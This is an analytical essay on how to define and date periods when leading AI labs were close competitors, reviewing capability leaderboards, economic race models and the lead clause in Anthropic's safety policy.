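# Measuring when leading AI labs were close competitors

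## Why anyone dates the periods when AI labs were close

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the gap between them has changed a lot since 2023. In March of that year, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4. It stayed in first place for about a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many tests. By October 2026, no company had a comparable lead. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were tied at 169, with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon at 166.

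Ratings based on users' votes had also converged. On Arena, which ranks models by such votes, OpenAI's top model had 1,322 points in early 2023 and Google's had 1,117, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other.

Theories of technology races often predict that developers take less care when a rival is close, because a company may then lose its lead by spending an extra month on testing. To check whether this is true of AI labs, researchers have to compare how the labs behaved when they were close with how they behaved when they were not. That requires a definition of "close" and dates for the periods that meet it.

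August 2026 is a good example of the trouble. That month Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the leading labs to Formula 1 drivers under a yellow flag, all slowing down at once without any formal agreement to do so. Suppose they really had slowed. Whether that counts against the prediction depends on how close they were. On the ECI they had been very close: in June the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI stood about a point apart. The business press had a different picture. The Wall Street Journal, in a report that 凤凰网's *领先优势丧失、上市蒙阴影，OpenAI如何被Anthropic反超？* (2026) relayed in Chinese, described OpenAI as having fallen behind Anthropic, whose revenue was growing faster and whose valuation was higher. So the same few weeks are a counterexample if closeness means test scores, and may fit the prediction perfectly well if it means money. (Siegler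 also pointed to a White House plan to vet frontier models before release, which could slow everybody down whatever the gaps.)

### Labs, models, benchmarks and leaderboards

A frontier lab is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability available at the time. Membership changes as that level rises, so a company that stops improving its models drops out.

A model is the trained system that produces the answers in a product such as ChatGPT. A company releases a model when it lets outsiders use it, whether through an app, through a paid connection for programmers (an API), or by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download. Companies tend to release models in families. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which have ECI scores of about 150, 146 and 141 in Epoch AI's table. The gap between the highest and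 lowest of these scores was three times the gap between Google and the leaders in October 2026.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Most benchmarks have a maximum score, and models have been reaching it quickly. Stanford HAI reports that the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rose from roughly 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. Once several labs score near the maximum, a benchmark can make them look tied even if their models differ in ability. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch AI also uses for the ECI, is meant to avoid this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, so that harder tests can separate models that score alike on easier ones.

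A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, sometimes based on benchmark results. On Arena (formerly LMArena, and before that Chatbot Arena), users see two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The site's operators turn these votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

### Distance in points and distance in months

The level gap is the difference in score between two labs' best models, measured on the same scale at the same date. The time gap is how long, in days or months, the trailing lab needs to reach the leader's current level.

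The level gap and the time gap can give very different impressions of how close two labs are. Suppose that on 1 January the best model from an invented lab, Alder, scores 150, while the best from another, Birch, scores 148. Birch has been gaining a quarter of a point a month, and if that pace holds, it will reach 150 on 1 September. The level gap is two points, which would look negligible on most charts, but the time gap is eight months. Alder will probably have improved by September, but the time gap measures only how long Birch takes to reach Alder's January level.

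A parity period is a dated period when the gap between named labs stays below a stated threshold on a stated measure. On 1 January, Alder and Birch are at parity if the threshold is three points, but not if it is three months. Either threshold is valid, but if Alder then halves its safety testing, the case supports the race theory under the first and counts against it under the second.

The rate of progress in the real data has not been constant either. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. If a trailing lab improves at the same pace as the frontier, a gap that would once have taken ten months to close now takes a little over five. A fixed threshold in points therefore allows a shorter lag in months than it used to, and anyone comparing 2023 with 2026 has to decide whether to fix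 the threshold in points or in months.

Measuring a lead in months also has a drawback, since its length is unknown until a rival catches up. When OpenAI released GPT-4, the scores could show how many points ahead it was, but not that the lead would last about a year. If the theory is about what developers do when they believe a rival is close, using a time gap worked out afterwards assumes they knew something they did not.

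### Who was ahead, from 2023 to December 2026

Through 2023 OpenAI led on both Arena and the ECI. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead early in 2024 (The Decoder, *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*). That October Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI’s lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*, reported an annual industry survey's finding that models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta had matched OpenAI's GPT-4o or narrowly beaten it on some benchmarks. OpenAI kept an edge in reasoning with its new o1 model. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came within five Arena points of o1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached first place on Arena that year, and in November Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed OpenAI's best model in Epoch AI's table, but GPT-5.2 passed it 23 days later. By March 2026 Anthropic was first on Arena and OpenAI was first on the ECI. In June ProPakistani reported that Claude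 Fable 5 had given Anthropic its first ECI lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra then put OpenAI back in front, with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Claude Opus 5.5 had drawn level by late October. In late November Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported the two companies tied again at about 174, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models then at the top of the ECI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

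### What has to be settled before anyone can give a date

Identifying parity periods in that history requires choosing which labs to compare, which of their models to count, which scale to use, how small a gap counts as close, and which calendar dates to use. Every measure involves these choices, including those whose makers never mention them.

In the autumn of 2026, commentators disagreed about which labs were in the race. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, described a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Parekh, writing on 26 November, called it a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later, Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, named Anthropic and Google instead. Pejic argued that Anthropic's stock market listing had opened a source of capital that OpenAI lacked, and that Google could fund itself. This is a forecast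 about who will be able to afford the next models, and it could be right even if OpenAI had one of the two best models that week.

Lists of labs also go out of date. In March 2026 Meta's best model on Arena scored 1,335, 168 points behind Anthropic's, so a researcher drawing up a list that month could reasonably have left Meta out. By early September the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among all labs on its own index. The scales differ, so the two results don't measure how far Meta climbed, but they suggest that fixing a list in advance is risky. But if researchers add a lab only once it has caught up, the labs on the list will look close largely because of how they were chosen.

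Which lab is ahead can also depend on which models are counted. On 23 April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and a more powerful version, GPT-5.5 Pro, which have 158.6 and 161.3 points in Epoch AI's table. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June, has 161.0. OpenAI is ahead by 0.3 points if the Pro version is included. If it is left out, perhaps because few customers use it, Anthropic is ahead by 2.4. Models that nobody outside the lab can use are a harder case. Parekh notes that OpenAI has published a measurement of an internal model that already improves on GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public one. If labs hurry because of how strong their rivals' models are, released or not, comparing only released models may measure the wrong thing.

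Which lab ranks first can depend on the scale. Benaich reported Anthropic first on Artificial Analysis's index and Google first on Arena in the same month. Even within the ECI, the order depends on the subject. When GPT-6 Astra led overall, Lee found it well ahead in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering against 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new benchmark of 206 professional tasks but called it bad at software engineering. A lab that sells mainly to programmers may care only about the gap in software engineering.

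The choice of capability scale can change a study's conclusions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, reran its tests with the frontier defined by Arena ratings and then by Artificial Analysis's index. Two of its findings kept their direction on both scales, but another held only with the Arena ratings. The audit didn't study caution at AI companies, so it isn't direct evidence about races, but it does give researchers a reason to be wary of relying on a single scale.

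Any threshold is partly arbitrary, though some are worse than others. In October 2026, a threshold of two ECI points would have put Anthropic and OpenAI at parity and excluded Google, while a threshold of four would have included Google. With a much lower threshold, measurement error becomes a problem. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a range of 158.4 to 170.3 and Claude Fable 5 a range of 158.2 to 169.2, so the 0.3-point gap between them is too small to distinguish from zero. Researchers may also be tempted to pick a threshold after seeing the data. Stanford HAI remarked that the top four companies were within 25 Arena points of each other in March 2026 (a year earlier, the top four models spanned about 97). A 25-point threshold taken from that remark would be bound to find parity that month.

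Leads are hard to date because a model can be published before the public can use it. Epoch AI's table lists OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, so a rival would have known about the model for nearly four months before any customer could use it. OpenAI's lead began in December if a lead is something competitors react to, or in April if it is something users can buy. Gemini 4 Argon went to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October. Many leads now last weeks, so a two-week difference in the start date is a sizeable share of their length.

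A model's score can also change after it is published. When ProPakistani reported Anthropic's return to first place in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had 161 points and GPT-5.5 Pro had 160. In the table that Epoch AI published later, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 of a point, although neither model had changed. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, as its *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains, so new results for some models can shift the scores of others. Whether the data show Anthropic taking the lead that June therefore depends on when they were downloaded.

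## What "close" means in models of technology races

The prediction that labs take less care when a rival is close comes largely from mathematical models, which define closeness differently. Some use the distance between the top two competitors, and others use a firm's distance behind the leader. In several, the gap is not a factor, and the danger depends on the number of rivals, the size of the prize or what competitors believe about each other. ECI scores are reasonable evidence for testing a theory about the top two, but they may be almost irrelevant to a theory about beliefs.

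### The lead as a budget for precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect that risk, because the losers never finish an AI.

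A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Closeness matters most directly when every team knows every other team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues show that the leader's safety level then equals its capability lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

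Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and an enmity of 0.5. The lead is 0.3, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves it with a score of 0.3. The second team can beat that only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, and a win would then be worth just under 0.3 to it. If it lets the leader win, it has a 0.6 chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which also comes to 0.3, so it gains nothing by cutting its safety to win. If the leader instead chose a safety level of 0.7, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. That win would be worth just under 0.4 to it, against an expected 0.35 from losing, so it would cut its safety. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to do this is therefore 0.6.

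The same formula gives these chances of disaster for other leads:

| Leader's lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

The model subtracts safety from capability, so a lead of 1 means that a rival could at most draw level by dropping every precaution. A gap in ECI points can't be put into the formula without an estimate of how much a lab would gain by skipping safety work. Suppose that skipping all of it would bring a lab's next model forward by four months. A two-month lead would then equal 0.5 in the model. If skipping it would save only one month, the same two-month lead would be enough for complete safety at any level of enmity.

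Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less. In the no-information case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so no team can react to a gap. Each team chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), again up to 1, where *µ* is the highest possible capability and *n* is the number of teams. In the private-information case, each team knows only its own capability, *x*, and chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weak teams take risks no matter how far away their rivals are.

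With two teams, full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the formulas give a zero chance of disaster with no information, 33% with private information and 42% with public information. Private information is safer than public information here because the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak, whereas with public information the winner can also be reckless when both teams are strong but close in capability. At low enmity, and when precautions matter a lot compared with capability, private information can be the more dangerous of the two. If labs resemble these teams, public leaderboards may change the behaviour that researchers use them to study.

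More teams also mean more danger in the public case, but only because they tend to shrink the leader's lead. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between first and second is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. A new team that finishes fourth does not affect the danger. The relevant measure is therefore the gap between the top two labs when both know how large it is.

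### Neck-and-neck firms

Economists call an industry "neck-and-neck" when its firms have equally good technology. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models industries with two firms each, where technology advances in steps. The firms are either level (neck-and-neck) or one step apart. Larger gaps can't last, because a firm that falls further behind automatically learns to copy the leader's previous technology.

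In the model, competition is fiercer when two level firms find it harder to keep prices up together. Level firms then do more research, because they earn little until one of them gets ahead. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. A firm that is behind then does less research, because it would earn less after catching up.

Suppose each step doubles productivity and a laggard that does no research still catches up at a rate of 0.1 per period. Under their formulas, going from full collusion to none then raises each level firm's innovation rate from 0.61 to 0.90 and lowers the laggard's own from 0.46 to 0.35.

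To test the model on real industries, Aghion and colleagues measured closeness using total factor productivity, which is roughly how much a firm produces from a given amount of labour, capital and other inputs. They took the most productive firm in each industry as the frontier and calculated how far below it each other firm was, as a proportion. If the frontier firm has a productivity of 100 and another firm has 80, the second firm's gap is 0.2. They then averaged the gaps within each industry and treated industries with a below-median average as more neck-and-neck.

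The data covered 311 firms in 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994. In the more neck-and-neck industries, firms had more patents (weighted by how often other patents cited them) at any given level of competition, and their patenting changed more when competition changed. Industries with more competition, measured by lower profit margins, had larger technology gaps on average. Fierce competition is therefore different from technological closeness, and a price war between AI companies wouldn't show that their models were equally good.

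It would be risky to copy this measure for AI labs.

 

An industry whose three firms have productivities of 100, 99 and 40 has an average gap of about 0.2, while one with 100, 80 and 80 has an average gap of about 0.13. The second industry therefore counts as more neck-and-neck, even though the first has a near tie at the top, which is the dangerous case in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. A median threshold would also classify about half of all months as close, however far apart the labs were. Patents measure innovation, so using them to predict caution requires assuming that extra effort to innovate comes at the expense of precautions.

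Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, looked for racing behaviour among makers of computer disk drives. The industry suits such a test because the data a drive stores per unit of disk surface is a physical measure of who is ahead. Lerner compared the leader with the firms behind it and found that the trailing firms innovated more, as earlier theoretical work by the economist Jennifer Reinganum had predicted. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use and when there were many entrants. In both situations, firms may have less reason to watch one another.

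A study like this needs to measure which lab is behind as well as by how much. If Anthropic and OpenAI are two ECI points apart, a parity measure treats them identically, but Lerner's result implies that the lab behind should be putting in more effort.

In many older race models, though, being behind doesn't matter, because a firm's chance of a breakthrough depends only on what it spends today. A firm that has done five years of research is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than a newcomer spending the same amount. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, let past research also affect the chance of a breakthrough and found that, under some conditions, the firm that is behind works to catch up.

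### When the laggard takes the risks

Some models predict that a laggard will also be reckless, which is different from trying harder. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states competing over a dangerous technology. Each state's knowledge grows partly by chance, so the one behind may overtake the leader. In every period a state can wait, use a safer but weaker version of the technology, or use a stronger version that is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster for both states.

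If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard does not cut corners until it has caught up. Closeness then increases the danger, as the usual theory predicts. If enmity is high and the laggard is capable, it cuts corners while it is behind, and the shared risk falls when it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those who are level have a fair chance without cheating, but a runner who is slightly behind may be able to win only by taking a short cut.

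If the danger is greatest at a moderate gap, a study that divided the history of AI into parity periods and everything else would put the riskiest months in the second group, which would make parity look safe.

A moderate gap can also have the opposite effect. Stafford and Trager (2022) studied pacts in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They found that when technological leadership is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. The result differs because states can bargain in this model. Which prediction applies to AI labs may therefore depend on whether they can make and keep deals, which capability scores don't measure.

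*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence about laggards. People played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, to at most 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

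The results didn't support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players in the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe about equally often, and players' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people, players were more likely to choose Unsafe when they were behind and less likely when they were ahead. This evidence is fairly weak, because in the full analysis the effect of position was statistically significant only when the researchers accounted for a player's first choice (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.113 otherwise). The opponent's choice in the previous round was a much steadier predictor, and Unsafe play tended to provoke more Unsafe play.

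Winners had, on average, chosen Unsafe more often than losers, presumably because it moved them faster. Someone who looked only at the final positions could conclude that leaders are more reckless. For AI labs, this means measuring the gap before a lab decides about testing or release, since that decision can change the gap.

### Races that depend on the number of rivals or the prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines the number of firms racing rather than the gaps between them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the paper's model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger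 share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

In the model, each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level, and to lose if it is above that level. Firms race even when they expect to lose because, as Dziuda told the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical level, but makes it more dangerous when the number is above it.

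*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reaches a similar result through a different mechanism. As the number of labs grows, each lab takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals whose prizes it could take. In the paper's calibrated cases, total risk rises as the number of labs goes from one to five.

In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), by contrast, the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and additional players make everyone *less* reckless. All players choose the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player determines whether that level can last. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the two models' results presumably differ because of their assumptions. A researcher who found that caution fell as more labs entered would have evidence for the 2026 model and against the 2025 one, even without measuring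 the gaps between labs.

Even when there is no gap between two firms, a larger reward for being first can make them release sooner. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two identical firms whose systems become better and safer the longer they work on them. The first to release gets more than half the market, so each has a reason to release just before the other. In one version of Qi's example, a system closes the distance to perfection at a rate of 1 per year and firms discount the future at 10% a year. A firm with no rival would then wait about 2.4 years. With two firms, the formula gives a release after less than nine months if the first gets 60% of the market, and after a little over three months if it gets 75%.

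*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which nearly all the benefit goes to the winner. Firms may then deploy as fast as they can even though they expect this to leave them worse off. A greater risk of catastrophe makes this outcome possible under a wider range of conditions.

Competition can also slow firms down. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a firm may delay its release to learn from a rival's experience. The paper finds that a rush to release is more likely when the firms' technologies are more alike. "Close" here means having similar technology, which labs can have without having similar scores, and vice versa.

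### What rivals know and believe

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers the clearest case in which close competitors can still be careful. Two firms advance at the same speed, so the gap between them is zero while both are advancing. The risk of disaster depends only on the leading firm's technology. Each firm can permanently stop advancing and keep earning from what it has built.

Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 2% if its rival stood still, but carry a 1% risk of disaster. The firm would keep working. Later, when another month would add only 0.5%, it would prefer to stop, provided its rival stops too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, neither will work past the point where the extra profit no longer outweighs the risk, even if the firms are perfectly matched.

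Firms may fail to stop racing if they are slow to detect that a rival has stopped or if trust is low. When detection is very slow, there are outcomes in which neither firm ever stops. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop, in a setting where both would prefer a joint halt. With little trust, the firms always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster. With a lot of trust, an endless race between rational firms becomes very unlikely. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

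The results of *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* also depend on beliefs. Two labs each have a private system for detecting danger, and each must decide whether to start an expensive safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because labs fear losing their position, they demand very strong evidence before they act, and a lab that receives a warning may suspect its rival of exaggerating. A warning is most believable when the recipient is close to being able to check the evidence itself. Labs that are close in their ability to verify a danger may therefore find it easier to be cautious together.

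Labs can also be wrong about the gap. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm's internal capabilities become visible to others only after a delay. Suppose two labs are level, each improving by a point a month and releasing its models three months late. If each compares its internal model with the other's public one without allowing for the delay, each will think it is three points ahead, and neither will feel any pressure from how close they actually are. The same problem affects any safety policy that makes a lab's precautions depend on its rivals' capabilities, because the lab can act only on what it knows or suspects about them.

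### Four quantities that can disagree

The models in which closeness matters measure it in four different ways. The first is the current gap in capability, which Armstrong and colleagues measure relative to what a rival could gain by cutting corners. The second is the expected time to catch up, which matters to a lab deciding whether it has time for another month of testing. The third is the chance of being overtaken before a prize is won, which matters in models such as Stafford and colleagues', where progress is uncertain and winning brings a lasting advantage. The fourth is the gap that the labs believe exists.

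The invented labs Alder and Birch show how much these can differ. On 1 January, as before, Alder leads by 150 points to 148, and Birch is on course to catch up in eight months. Suppose Birch is also training a new model, which will be ready on 1 March and has a one-in-three chance of scoring 153. If it fails, Birch continues at its old pace. On 1 April a government will give a large contract to the lab with the best model, and Alder will have no new model before then. Alder's managers have heard a false rumour that Birch's new model is already finished and scores 153.

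The level gap is still two points. The expected time to catch up is now six months (a one-third chance of two months and a two-thirds chance of eight). Alder has a one-in-three chance of being overtaken before the contract is awarded, but its managers believe it is already three points behind.

If the government moves the award to 1 February, the chance of losing the lead before the award falls to zero, while the level gap and the expected time to catch up stay the same. If the rumour is corrected, only the believed gap changes. Suppose Alder cuts its safety testing in January. A researcher using a leaderboard would see that Alder became less careful while narrowly ahead, and would count this as support for the theory that leaders with small leads skimp on safety, but Alder's managers would say they were trying to catch up.

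## What labs' own safety policies count as a lead

Unlike Alder, several real AI companies have written rules about what to do when a rival is near. Their published safety policies let competitors' positions change how careful the company has to be, so the wording shows what the companies count as being ahead or matched. Only one of these documents, from 2018, uses a length of time to describe closeness.

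### Anthropic's promise before and after February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. However, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

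*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces how Anthropic's exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have acted only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, any frontier developer with weaker safeguards could trigger it, though Anthropic promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate.

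Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps the new structure, which separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever others do, but says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It argues that this is a collective action problem, because if one careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

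Before the change, Anthropic could set aside a promise if a rival was careless. Now few conditions can hold it to a promise, and one of them is that it has no close rival.

### The clause for a lab in the lead

The conditional promises are in Appendix A of the policy. Its "Anthropic in the lead" scenario applies if Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then be able to argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." This resembles the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader uses its lead to take precautions.

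Of these terms, only "highly capable" has a definition, which can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second is that AI progress is running at double the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help, with automation as a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and better algorithms together normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, they would instead multiply it by about 81.

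This definition is hard to apply to a competitor because it refers to Anthropic's staff and to progress as Anthropic has observed it. It is unclear, for example, whether OpenAI's model would have to replace OpenAI's researchers or Anthropic's. The July version also makes clear that a lab doesn't meet the pace test if AI only keeps its progress from slowing. If a rival had a model as good as Anthropic's but its computing power was growing more slowly, its progress might never double. Anthropic could then count as ahead under the pace test even though the two labs were level.

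The policy doesn't define the other terms. "Soon" might mean six weeks or a year. Anthropic doesn't specify how large a "significant" lead is, what unit it is measured in, or what the lead is in. (Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* of having given up parts of a "commercial lead", which is a different kind of lead.) The policy also doesn't name the competitors.

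Anthropic relies on its own evidence to decide whether a scenario applies. According to Appendix A, the company will often lack the information to know and will have to use its best judgement. The policy assigns judgement calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic also needs stronger evidence to start a delay than to continue one. It needs clear evidence that nobody is close before it starts a delay, but it can end one once it stops believing that its lead is significant. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that every rival is at least six months away. That is hardly clear evidence, so it would not start a delay, but the same estimate might be enough to continue an existing one.

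Appendix A has two more scenarios. If Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors at or near the threshold can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and will delay until it can. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

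None of this covers a rival that is both level with Anthropic and careless, the case race theorists worry about most. However, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it may pause in any circumstances it considers appropriate, and it says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where Appendix A doesn't require it. That is a statement of willingness, and outsiders can't check whether the company has kept to it.

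### Gaps of one, three and nine months

Suppose that Anthropic crosses the threshold on 1 January and knows for certain that its nearest rival will cross it one, three or nine months later. Suppose also that "soon" and "significant" share a single cut-off, so that a rival within two months, say, will be there soon and a lead under two months is insignificant. If Anthropic stops work completely and the rival keeps going, the lead shrinks by a month every month. The longest delay that the clause can require is then the gap minus the cut-off:

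| Rival's distance behind | Cut-off of 2 months | Cut-off of 6 months | Cut-off of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | none | none | none |
| 3 months | 1 month | none | none |
| 9 months | 7 months | 3 months | none |

A one-month lead produces no delay under any of these cut-offs. A lead that short wouldn't be much use anyway, since Anthropic gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on its risk reports, which would take up the whole lead. A three-month lead produces a delay only if the cut-off is short. With a nine-month lead, Anthropic could have to delay for seven months or not at all, depending on the cut-off. A one-year cut-off strains the ordinary meaning of "soon", but the policy doesn't exclude it.

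The table also assumes that the rival's speed is constant. If the rival speeds up by half, it makes nine months' progress in six, and under the six-month cut-off the promised delay disappears. Such changes are likely to be common when the clause applies, because it concerns models that accelerate AI research.

The least realistic assumption is that a lab knows exactly how far behind its rival is. If Anthropic thought there was an 80% chance that the rival was nine months behind and a 20% chance that it was one month behind, the expected gap would be 7.4 months. Even so, the 20% chance means Anthropic would not have clear evidence that no rival was about to catch up.

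OpenAI dealt with this better in its 2018 Charter. The company promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. This includes a probability and a time span, so a panel of forecasters could at least try to judge whether a rival met it. If Anthropic's clause applied when there was less than a 10% chance of any competitor crossing the threshold within six months, people could argue about the forecast without also arguing about what "soon" means.

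The Charter concerns how near a rival is to AGI, whereas Anthropic's clause concerns how far apart the labs are as they approach a threshold. Two labs a month apart and ten years from AGI wouldn't trigger the Charter. If both were probably within two years of AGI, the Charter could apply whether they were one month apart or nine, provided the rival was ahead and met OpenAI's safety standard. The consequences differ too, since OpenAI promised to stop competing and Anthropic promises only to use up its lead.

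### What happened when Anthropic reached the threshold

Part of Anthropic's clause became relevant in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended its share prospectus on 10 November to say that it had met the automated research threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. In its document on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

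Both statements can be true, but they make the clause awkward to apply. Anthropic's policy treats "highly capable" as a property of a model, but here the company met the threshold through a forecast about its pace. The words "will imminently develop" may cover that forecast, depending on how soon the expected models will arrive, but according to Zinner the prospectus gives no date.

The condition about competitors looks much harder to satisfy. Later that month Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on the ECI. A tie on a general scale makes it difficult to have clear evidence that OpenAI's research isn't about to double in speed, though the tie doesn't show that it is.

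Even Anthropic's position was hard to establish. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on extensive non-public data about the company's research and found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner reported that METR had calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, just short of double, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, thought by early November that Anthropic had crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). If well-informed people with access to Anthropic's data can't agree about Anthropic, the company is unlikely to have clear evidence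 about OpenAI.

Labs also have good reason to keep such evidence from one another. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could speed up other developers. If OpenAI does the same, Anthropic won't have the evidence it needs to apply its own clause.

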